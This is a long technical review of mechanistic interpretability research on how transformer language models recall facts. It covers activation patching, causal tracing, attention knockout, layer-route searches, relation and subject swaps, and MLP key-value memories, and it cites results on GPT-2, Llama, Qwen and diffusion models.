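Causal tracing puts clean states into a corrupted run, which tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer. Putting a corrupted state into a clean run instead tests whether the clean state was necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two tests can give different results.

If a model needs two components together, restoring only one of them in a corrupted run doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, as with the backup attention heads described earlier, restoring one brings the answer back and corrupting one has no effect.

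A restored state also contains what lower layers computed. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to recover the answer, even though that output depended on the head and both words. Similarly, the restored state at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL contains everything that layers 0 to 15 added, so its large effect doesn't show that layer 15 itself made the important contribution.

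Meng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by restoring a hidden state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restored states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs instead did not produce a similar pattern. The subject's early hidden states therefore need further processing by MLPs, most of which is complete by the middle layers. This is better evidence for the role of MLPs than the comparison of peaks, because it shows that the effect of the early states depends on them. The test can't identify a particular layer, since it disabled all the MLPs at that position together.

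### How noise and scoring change the location

Instead of adding noise, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject by replacing it with another of the same type, using 145 pairs of equal-length prompts. For example, they paired "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with a prompt about Kinkakuji Temple, whose answer is Kyoto. When they restored GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs at the last subject token, the effect had a clear peak in the middle layers, around layer 16, with noise, but that peak almost disappeared with a replaced subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

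They suspect that noise, besides hiding the subject, creates embeddings the model never encountered in training, so later components may stop working properly. They found signs of this in GPT-2 small on sentences where John and Mary go somewhere and John gives something to Mary. Some attention heads near the end of the model normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary" instead, the heads still worked normally, but with the names' roles switched.

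The results with noise could still be correct, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim otherwise. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than adding noise did. But a peak that depends so heavily on the type of corruption is weak evidence for a precise location. The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues used noise of three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and with much less noise the total effect became too small to trace.

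Researchers can also control what they trace by choosing which word to replace. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre finds components that distinguish the two landmarks, while patching between "the city of" and "the country of" finds those that respond to the relation. A component that only registers that the answer should be a place behaves the same way in the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, so patching between them won't find it, even if the model needs it to answer.

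The choice of score can even move the effect to another token. Many researchers use the difference between two answers' scores, known as the logit difference:

score difference = score(Paris) − score(Kyoto)

Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the middle subject tokens:

| Type of corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using score difference |
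|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly has the largest effect only when probability is the measure. With noise as the corruption and the score difference as the measure, the middle tokens had more effect than the last one. Restoring states at the early site Meng and colleagues found does help, but how sharply that site stands out depends partly on how they measured it.

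Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If the right answer is already down to 3% in the corrupted run, a component that lowers its score can reduce its probability by at most 3 percentage points and will look harmless. The score difference avoids this problem, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most. However, a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score and so appear to help the right one. They recommend checking several measures.

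### Errors in gradient estimates

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and patching them one at a time takes a separate run for each head and prompt. Attribution patching is a cheaper estimate that covers all of them with a single backward pass, the calculation that models also use in training:

estimated effect = gradient · (clean output − corrupted output)

The gradient is how steeply the answer's score changes with a component's output in the corrupted run. Brinton and colleagues used gradient-based estimates to find translation heads. Like the importance scores of Michel and colleagues, these estimates assume a constant slope, here from the corrupted output to the clean one. In the earlier example with two layers, the slope at 1% is about one percentage point per unit of score, so the estimate for both layers together would be 4 points, compared with a true gain of 35.

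Zhang and Wang (2026) measured these errors in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of true effects. On factual prompts, the error was between 42% and 69% in five models with 410 million to 9 billion parameters. It was between 15% and 22% in the five models tested on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Part of the difference may come from the type of corruption, since the factual prompts had one token replaced with a random word and the other sentences had their names swapped.

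Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change, and the curvature of the patched component itself was a poor guide to it. A correction therefore has to include the rest of the network:

correction = ½ · δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's output, and H describes how the slope varies along the way. Applying this correction in five small steps lowered the error in Llama 3.1 8B from 19.8% to 3.5% on the sentences with names, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on factual prompts. Bad estimates can also rank important heads too low. In GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate. For facts, these estimates can suggest which components to patch directly, but they aren't reliable enough to determine which ones matter.

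### Early attention in Qwen models

Most of the early evidence came from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts that each model answered correctly. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLPs had the largest effect at the last subject token, as in the original study. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, restoring early attention outputs had an unusually large effect.

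A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but it isn't independent evidence, because DeepSeek made it by training an existing Qwen model on the outputs of its larger R1 model. Another DeepSeek model in the study, made the same way from Llama 8B, showed no clear contribution from attention at the last subject token. The pattern therefore seems to come from the original model and survive the later training.

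Choe and colleagues then ran a severing test like the one Meng and colleagues used. They restored a clean hidden state but set either the attention part or the MLP back to its corrupted output in the layers where that part's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored state's effect disappeared.

| Model | Severing attention (%) | Severing MLPs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
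| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

The results of the severing test conflict with those of the restoring test. Severing attention did the least damage in the two models where restoring it had looked most useful, and severing MLPs did serious damage in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the severing test underestimates the importance of attention because information can bypass a severed attention part.

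Both tests could also be right. The noise damages the subject's identity, and clean attention outputs can restore it at the last subject token, where MLPs then use it to produce the fact. The severing test starts from a state that already contains the subject's identity, so attention contributes less. In that case, early attention in Qwen supplies the MLPs with the subject's identity, and its large effect isn't evidence that it stores facts.

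A third test supported the role of attention. Choe and colleagues zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the Qwen model and the DeepSeek model built on it, zeroing attention in early layers greatly reduced this count. But the measure counts any word associated with the subject, so it doesn't show whether the model recalls the requested fact. It also can't separate recalling facts from recognising the name.

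Recognising a name often means joining several tokens, so they repeated the restoring test with 100 single-token subjects. Early attention still stood out in the Qwen-based models. Joining tokens is therefore unlikely to be the only reason it stands out, although a head can also restore a single-token subject's identity by attending to its own position.

The model families don't divide cleanly either. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and blocking it lowered the count of related words in Llama 3.2 3B. Results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen were inconsistent. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP widths, numbers of heads, attention designs and vocabularies, and found no single feature that explained the pattern. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B have MLPs of similar width but showed different patterns. There is good evidence that early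 attention matters more in Qwen-based models than in most of the others, but weaker evidence that it matters more than the MLPs do.

### How few layers are enough

Causal tracing finds states with large effects, but a fact could also depend on many layers that each have smaller effects. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each. Every answer was a single token that the model already predicted correctly.

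They began by freezing the subject's hidden states. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they took the states at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and reused them at those positions in every higher layer, while the model processed the rest of the prompt as usual. If the model still answered "German", the subject needed no further processing. On average, the earliest layer at which this worked was 4.61 in Llama, which has 32 layers, and 7.97 in Qwen, which has 36. For some facts, it was as late as layer 15 or 20.

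These layers are lower than the early site in GPT-2 XL, even as a fraction of model depth. The models and the measurements both differ. Freezing finds the first state that is good enough, while causal tracing finds the state with the largest average effect. Freezing also keeps the whole subject clean, while causal tracing leaves the other subject tokens noisy.

Hochman and colleagues next checked whether the model needed every layer up to that point. They ran a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and put the hidden states for "Bill Gates" into the layers they wanted to bypass. Only the layers they kept processed "Angela Merkel", each taking the output of the previous kept layer as its input. If the answer stayed "German", the bypassed layers weren't needed.

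The search started from the embeddings and always tried the longest jump first. In the example, the model could stop processing the subject after layer 9. Jumping from the embeddings to layer 5 gave "English", but jumping to layer 4 gave "German", so layer 4 became the first step. From there, the longest successful jump was to layer 8.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the main route | 4.61 | 7.97 |
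| Average number of layers in the main route | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative route | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average number of layers in the alternative route | 8.5 | 9.5 |

Most facts needed several layers, but not always consecutive ones. Qwen often skipped layers, while two-thirds of Llama's main routes used every layer up to the last one. Broad relations, such as which continent a place is on, sometimes needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as where a company has its headquarters, but this order wasn't consistent between the two models.

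Hochman and colleagues say that the answer is fully available once the main route ends, but their own tests suggest that this holds for only some facts. When they replaced the subject's state from that point on with the other person's, the answer was wrong in over 99% of cases, so the model clearly depends on that state. But when they gave the higher layers only the final state and filled all the lower layers with the other person's states, the answer was wrong for 44.5% of facts in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. In those cases, later positions also depended on information from the subject's earlier states.

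In about 15% of routes, information about the subject had to move to later positions as early as layer 0, before the model could plausibly have worked out the answer. Some of the work may therefore happen at later positions, which the next section covers. Since a layer can be necessary without storing anything, a route through five layers doesn't show that all five store parts of the fact.

### Alternative routes

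Hochman and colleagues looked for alternative routes by repeating the search without requiring it to end where the main route had ended. For about 80% of facts, they found a different set of layers that also gave the right answer, usually longer and much higher in the model. For about a third of the prompts in each model, they could also join the beginning of the main route to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer. This redundancy would help explain why removing a layer often doesn't change a model's answer.

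The depth of these alternative routes depends partly on the method. When the bypassed layers held the subject's own earlier state instead of another person's, the alternative routes stayed about the same length, but their average last layer rose from 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. The main routes hardly changed. Hochman and colleagues suggest that conflicting information about another person forces the model to compute the answer earlier.

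The search also takes the longest jump available at each step and never goes back to try a shorter one, so it can miss other combinations. It looked for only two routes per fact, so there may be more. It counts a layer as unnecessary whenever the top prediction stays the same, so it would leave out a layer that made "German" much more probable but wasn't needed to keep it in first place.

The experiment shows that higher layers can produce the answer when the lower ones hold the wrong subject. But in a normal run, they receive a subject that the lower layers have already processed, and they may do nothing further with the fact. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether these alternative routes contribute to ordinary answers or are only remnants of training.

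## The route from subject to answer

Activation patching can show that the model's answer depends on the hidden state at "France", but not how later positions use that state. Only attention can carry information from there to the final position, where the model has to produce "Paris". Researchers block attention between chosen positions or copy states between prompts to find out when this happens, and they study what individual heads add to the answer to find out what information attention carries.

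### Blocking attention between positions

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced a method called attention knockout. To stop position i from attending to position j, they set the match between the query and the key to minus infinity before the softmax:

a(i, j) = exp(−∞) / Σ exp(match(i, m)) = 0

The other attention weights still add up to one, so the head attends more to the remaining positions. Blocking attention in a single layer has little effect if the same information can pass through in the next one. The researchers therefore blocked all heads in several consecutive layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

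Blocking attention from the final position to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, and the effect was largest in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject. The same trend appeared in prompts with a different word order.

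A knockout tests only direct transfer. Information about Beats Music could reach the word "owned" in an early layer and move from there to the final position. Blocking the connection across a window of layers makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and Hochman and colleagues found such early transfer in some of their routes. A small drop is therefore only weak evidence that nothing about the subject reached the final position, though a large drop does show that the connection matters.

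### Gathering attributes and extracting one

Geva and colleagues then examined what information the subject's position holds before any of it passes to the final position. They decoded the hidden state at the last subject token with the output matrix and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Choe and colleagues later used the same method.

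The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero cut the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. Early MLPs therefore supply most of the attributes that the output matrix can detect.

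To find where the model extracts the answer, the researchers decoded each layer's attention output at the final position. For 68.2% of prompts, the top token in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the relation words lowered it to 31.5%. It was 44.4% when the final position could attend only to itself and the last subject token.

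The subject needs more processing than the relation before the model can extract the answer. Geva and colleagues replaced the hidden states that attention reads in later layers with states from lower layers. Doing this at the subject reduced extraction by up to half, while doing it at the relation words reduced it less. Extraction succeeded for about 5% of prompts when the non-subject positions held raw embeddings, and for 59% when they held states from just one layer up.

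Geva and colleagues decoded the subject's own hidden state in cases where attention extracted the answer, and found that the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. The heads therefore do more than copy the top-ranked word. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights alone linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. They conclude that attention heads store some facts too.

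The conclusion that attention heads store facts is less certain than the order of the steps. The test of the heads' weights used token embeddings, but upper-layer heads receive heavily processed hidden states. The subject's hidden state may also already contain the answer in a form that the output matrix can't decode well. A head that only converts the answer to a decodable form would raise its rank just as much as a head that stores the fact.

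### Assembling a name from several tokens

The tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people, so a model has to combine them before it can recall the right sport. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, traced how Pythia 2.8B does this for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The model saw one example about golf, followed by a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Counting layers from 0, they simplified its computation to three steps:

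- Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the earlier name tokens to the position of the last one.
- The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this combination into a vector from which a linear map can read the sport.
- Attention heads higher up, above all one in layer 16, read the sport and raise its score at the final position.

To test the last step, they replaced everything above layer 16 with a linear classifier built, without any training, from the weights of the layer-16 head and the output matrix. The classifier chose the right sport for 98% of the athletes, and the full model was right for all of them. The classifier was already about 90% accurate when applied to the hidden states at layer 6.

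They then gave the model only the athlete's name and removed all attention from layer 2 upwards. The classifier was still 85% accurate at layer 6, and up to 94% accurate when the hidden states passed through more MLPs. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The model evidently looks up the sport whenever it processes the name, even without being prompted for it. For names with two tokens, the input to the MLPs could be just the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname.

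Nanda and colleagues could not explain how the MLPs get an athlete's sport from this sum. Probes for the sport improved throughout these layers. This contradicts the idea that the first few MLPs convert each name into a unique code, with no information about sports, and the later ones look it up. There may be little structure to find, since nothing about the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball.

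The layer-16 head also works at the last token of the athlete's name, where it attends to that same token and adds the sport to the residual stream. The next five most important heads get much of their contribution from reading this addition. The model therefore does some of the extraction at the subject, before attention moves the result to the final position.

### When a linear map gives the answer

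A classifier for three sports is an easy case. Hernandez and colleagues tried many more relations, and the linear maps described in the first section worked for almost half of them. They derived the maps from the model's own computation. If s is the subject's hidden state at some layer and F(s) is the top hidden state at the final position, their approximation is:

F(s) ≈ β · W · s + b

The matrix W records how each number in F(s) responds to a small change in each number in s, averaged over eight example facts. The vector b is the part that doesn't depend on the subject, and β is a factor above 1 that corrects for W's tendency to underestimate changes. These maps matched the model better than a linear regression trained on the same number of examples.

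The map also predicts how to change an answer. Suppose o is the final state that gives "trumpet" for Miles Davis, and o′ is the one that gives "guitar" for Cat Stevens. The required change to the Miles Davis state is:

Δs = W⁻¹ · (o′ − o)

In practice, Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse that ignores W's weakest directions. They found that adding Δs could control the model's output, so the maps capture more than a correlation.

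For other relations, such as a company and its CEO, the map often gave a different answer from the model, even though the tests included only facts that the model recalled correctly. The later layers must do something for these relations that a single linear map can't reproduce. One possible reason is that they have more possible answers, since nearly every company has a different CEO but there are few common instruments. The simple linear step that Nanda and colleagues found for athletes may therefore not extend to these relations.

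### Adding up partial evidence

Geva and colleagues describe extraction as a kind of query, in which the final position uses the relation to pick one attribute of the subject. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023), which mainly studies Pythia 2.8B, suggests that the selection is less precise. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so the study can split the head's direct effect on the answer's score into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens.

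Chughtai and colleagues found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their effect from the subject as from the relation. They extract the same attributes whatever the prompt asks, so one of them raises "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They raise many possible answers to the relation, such as a range of countries, and hardly depend on the subject.
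- Mixed heads draw on both. They often favour the right answer even in what they copy from the relation words, because information about the subject has already reached those positions.
- MLPs at the final position, like relation heads, raise many possible answers without favouring the right one.

The following invented scores show how such contributions can produce the right answer to "The Colosseum is in the country of":

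| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| MLPs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 5 |

On its own, the subject head would score Rome highest, the relation head would score Spain highest, and the MLPs would leave Italy and Spain tied. Adding their scores together puts Italy first, with a probability of about 71% after the softmax.

In this example, all three sources add the same amount to Italy's score, but ablating them one at a time would make them look unequal. Spain wins by 5 to 4 if the subject head is removed, but Italy still wins if the relation head or the MLPs are removed instead.

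Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts. They counted an answer as right if it was among the model's top ten tokens, though the correct answer usually ranked first. They measured only direct effects on the scores. In preliminary results, relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject in larger models.

They argue that this route helps explain the reversal curse, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B. Training strengthens a look-up that starts at A's tokens and the attention heads that extract B from the result, but neither helps the model get from B to A. They describe this evidence as indirect.

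### When the relation and the subject take control

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured the order of the steps by copying the hidden state at the final position from one prompt into another. The experiments used four models and eight types of prompt. Some asked for capitals, official languages or chemical symbols, and others for forms of words, such as plurals, past tenses and opposites. For "The capital of France is", the two basic swaps were:

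- Relation swap: copy the state from "The official language of France is". If the answer changes to "French", the copied state determines the relation.
- Subject swap: copy the state from "The capital of Japan is". If the answer changes to "Tokyo", the copied state determines which country the answer is about.

Agarwal tested every other layer and defined the onset of control as the first tested layer where swaps worked more than 40% of the time, both there and at the next layer tested.

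| Model | Number of layers | Relation onset | Subject onset | Gap (% of depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 31 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 44 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 31 |

The relation came first in all four models at each of four thresholds from 20% to 50%. The size of the gap is less certain, because the relation swap's success rises gradually and its onset therefore depends heavily on the threshold, while the subject onset barely moves. At a threshold of 50%, the gap shrinks to between 4 and 10 layers, or 14 to 28% of depth.

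The relation swap has a weakness. "French" is also the answer to the prompt that supplied the state, so the copied state could contain a finished answer. To check, Agarwal copied the state from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about the capital of France. The model would answer "Japanese" if the state contained a finished answer, and "French" if it carried only the relation.

At the best middle layer of each model, the models applied the donor prompt's relation to the original subject in 79 to 86% of cases and gave the donor prompt's answer in at most 11%. The donor's answer became dominant within two layers of the subject onset. This is good evidence that the final position first holds a relation that later layers can apply to whichever subject the prompt contains.

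Other controls checked whether any disturbance would produce the same pattern. Random vectors produced one of the expected changes in less than 1% of cases, and copying a prompt's own state back into it left at least 99.2% of answers unchanged. Copying in states from unrelated prompts almost never changed the relation, but in late layers it made the model give the unrelated prompt's answer in 92 to 97% of cases.

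That last result makes the subject onset harder to interpret. A late hidden state may contain the answer as well as the subject's identity, and the swap can't distinguish these cases. In Llama 3 8B, the onset is at layer 20, about where Gupta and colleagues' tuned lens first ranked one-token answers to factual questions at the top.

Agarwal also copied hidden states at the subject's position, for example replacing the state for "France" with the state for "Japan". In the early and middle layers, these swaps worked 90 to 100% of the time, while copying the final position's state worked about 2.4% of the time. In late layers, swaps at the subject worked 2 to 4% of the time, and copying the final position's state worked 88 to 97% of the time. The change came at or just after the subject onset.

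Agarwal concludes from this that the delay comes from moving information, not from a lack of knowledge. The early result shows only that the model still gets the country's identity from that position, since swapping the embeddings alone would also change the answer to Tokyo. The late result is more informative because it shows that the final position no longer depends on the subject's position.

Adding vectors to the hidden states showed the same order, with the relation taking effect before the subject. In middle layers, relation vectors produced the intended answer in 62 to 77% of cases, compared with 1 to 25% for subject vectors. In late layers, the success rate of subject vectors rose to between 43 and 95%.

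### Reading the relation from single heads

If attention brings the relation to the final position, the outputs of individual heads should show which relation the model is using. Popovič and Färber (2026) tested this in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, using linear probes on four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and natural sentences instead of fixed templates. The model first saw the whole sentence with both names blanked out, then wrote it out again, and the probes used the hidden states just before the second name.

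The probes had to choose among five relations after seeing five examples of each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. When each head's output was kept separate, the probes were right 90 to 91% of the time. Researchers more often probe the sum of these outputs over all heads, or similar whole-layer states, and probes on the full hidden state after attention were right 75 to 87% of the time.

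When the probes received only what each head had copied from the first name, accuracy fell to about 65%. Most of the information about the relation therefore came from other positions, which fits the knockout results. The probe results don't show that the model used this information, and the probes could have relied on words that give the relation away. But when Popovič and Färber traced the probes' predictions back to individual tokens, only a small share of the errors seemed to come from such shortcuts.

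### Facts that change with time

The prompt "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single right answer without a date. The answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies how four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters use the year in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model built on it, are not fully independent of each other.

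Attention knockout showed that information from the year travels by two routes. The right answer became less probable when attention from the subject to the year was blocked in the early-to-middle layers, and when attention from the final position to the year was blocked in the middle and later layers. Blocking attention from the relation words to the year had little effect.

On the first route, the year changes the subject's hidden state. Niwa and colleagues copied the state at the last subject token from a prompt about one year into an otherwise identical prompt about another year. This raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered the score of the second year's answer, and hardly changed the scores of answers from other years. A general "2010" vector estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the year seems to select among facts about this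 person.

The relation then affects which heads read the subject's state. Niwa and colleagues identified the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation, and removed only what those heads copied from the last subject token. This changed the top prediction in 52 to 67% of prompts, compared with 8 to 12% for randomly chosen heads with similarly large contributions. The relation clearly influenced what the model read from the subject in this experiment, whereas the subject heads found by Chughtai and colleagues extracted attributes even when they were irrelevant to the relation.

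On the second route, the final position attends to the year itself. Transferring only this signal from a prompt with one year to a prompt with another recovered 37 to 49% of the difference between the two answers' scores. Almost none of this recovery remained when Niwa and colleagues held the MLP outputs at the final position fixed. Attention therefore brings the year to the final position, where MLPs turn it into a preference for one answer.

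To see how the routes combine, they blocked all attention to the year except along one or both of them. They then measured the gain, which is how much each route increased the right answer's lead over another year's answer:

gain(subject route) + gain(direct route) ≈ gain(both routes)

The sum of the two routes' separate gains was within 5% of their joint gain in three models and 7% below it in the DeepSeek model. Together, the two routes gave 69 to 90% of the gain from unrestricted attention, so some information about the year travels by other paths. Both routes helped in 73 to 82% of the cases where at least one did.

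How much each route contributed depended on the relation. The subject route supplied 64 to 75% of the combined gain for questions about which office someone held, but only 20 to 46% for questions about sports teams. The two routes add separate amounts to the score, as the heads and MLPs do in the Colosseum example, and neither has to determine the answer alone.

### Recall in diffusion language models

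Masked diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, and every position can attend in both directions. In "Beats Music is owned by", the hidden state at "Music" can therefore include information about the relation that follows it, which is impossible in a left-to-right model. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) applied causal tracing to two such models, hiding the subject with mask tokens instead of noise. They scaled the effect so that 1 means full recovery of the answer's probability.

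In LLaDA-8B, restoring the attention output of layer 0 at the subject gave an effect of 0.24, while no single MLP had an effect much above 0.03. Restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 together gave 0.78, and adding the layer-0 attention raised this to 0.94. Most of the attention's effect came from the relation words. When the subject's tokens in layer 0 could attend only to those words, 84% of the effect remained, compared with 21% when they could attend only to one another. These percentages are approximate because the standard errors were about 0.04 on a total effect of 0.24.

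The model thus combines subject and relation in its first layer, and the MLPs above look up the fact from the combination.

The answer still reaches the masked position late. Up to about layer 24, restoring hidden states at the subject recovered 70 to 90% of the lost probability, while restoring the hidden state at the masked position did almost nothing. The effect shifted to the masked position between about layers 25 and 28, and only that position mattered in the last few layers. Dream-7B also showed a late shift to the masked position. Late shifts aren't unique to diffusion models, though, since the subject onset in Qwen 2.5 3B was at layer 32 of 36.

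The layers just before the handover seem mainly to preserve a result computed in earlier layers. Guo and colleagues restored the subject's states in layers 0 to 8 but held those in layers 18 to 25 at their corrupted values, and the effect fell from 0.95 to 0.02. When they instead restored layers 18 to 25 and held the early layers at their corrupted values, recovery was complete, because the restored states already contained what the early layers had computed.

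They also reversed the task by showing the answer and masking the subject. Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in the early layers now had a strong effect at the answer's position, as they previously had at the subject's. A diffusion model therefore has a route from answer to subject as well as from subject to answer. But this route doesn't guarantee that the model can produce the reverse fact, and Guo and colleagues note that reversal failures still occur in these models.

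### What short prompts leave untested

Most of these experiments use a short text that names one subject and one relation and stops just before the answer. In a long document, the subject may appear many times, or only as "she" in the sentence where the model has to supply the fact. Chughtai and colleagues warn that attributing an attention head's output to particular source words may be misleading in longer texts, because models can store information at the positions in between.

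Word order can also determine which routes are available. All of Agarwal's prompts put the relation before the subject, so the subject's position can attend to it. In Niwa and colleagues' prompts, the year always comes first, and the subject route depends on this order. They didn't test the reverse order because English sentences that put the year after the subject and still end with the answer are rare or need a different construction.

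Researchers also usually choose prompts that the model answers correctly and score only the first token of the answer. The results therefore describe successful recall better than wrong answers, and they provide little evidence about how a model completes a long name. The main experiments use models with at most 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether much larger models divide the work in the same way.

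Finally, a chatbot often writes several sentences before it gives an answer. It may recall a fact in the first sentence, then copy it from there when it gives the answer. Short fill-in prompts can't show how often that happens, or whether recall in the middle of a longer explanation follows the same route.

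## Neurons and weight edits: tests of where facts are stored

Hidden states exist only while a model processes a prompt, so patching them can show where a fact passes through but not which weights supply it. To find where a model stores facts, researchers have to study the weights themselves. Some have looked for single MLP neurons specific to one fact or subject, and others have rewritten an MLP's weights to change the model's answer. Both methods can change a model's output about a chosen fact, but critics have found explanations for this that don't require the fact to be stored where the change was made.

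### MLPs as key-value memories

A key-value memory holds pairs of vectors. It compares an input with every key and returns a mixture of the values, in which the values with the best-matching keys count most. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP has almost the same form:

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the hidden state at one position, and K and V are the MLP's two weight matrices. Neuron u's key is its input pattern, row u of K, and its value is its output vector, row u of V. These are different from an attention head's keys and values. The function f turns each match between x and a key into an activation, usually by setting negative numbers to zero or close to it. In a classic key-value memory, f is a softmax, so the weights on the values add up to one. An MLP's activations don't have to add up to one,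 so many neurons can be strongly active at once.

In the simplest case, an MLP could store the capital of France in one neuron. Its key would match the hidden state at "France" in a prompt about capitals, and its value would raise the score of "Paris".

Geva and colleagues studied what keys and values contain in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For ten random neurons in each layer, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated the neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, the texts mostly shared surface features, such as the same last word. From layer 10 upwards, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

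The values matched their keys much less clearly. Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to each value and checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that followed the text that most activated the neuron. In layers up to 10, this almost never happened, and in higher layers it happened at most 3.5% of the time. That rate is far above chance (0.0004%), but it means very few neurons simply detect a context and promote the next word.

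Single neurons rarely determined an MLP's output either. A typical text activated between 10 and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the MLP's whole output wasn't the top word for any single neuron's value. Researchers still use the formula, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It describes how an MLP could store a fact, but doesn't specify whether a fact takes up one neuron or thousands.

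### Neurons for single facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched the 12-layer BERT for neurons that express particular facts. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a masked token, and scored each neuron at the masked position:

attribution = w · ∫ ∂P(α · w)/∂w dα, for α from 0 to 1

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, and P(α · w) is the probability of "Dublin" when the activation is scaled down to α · w. In practice, they raised the activation from zero to normal in 20 steps and added up the slopes. When only one neuron changes, the exact integral equals the probability gained by switching that neuron on. If "Dublin" has a probability of 30% without the neuron and 45% with it, the attribution is 0.15.

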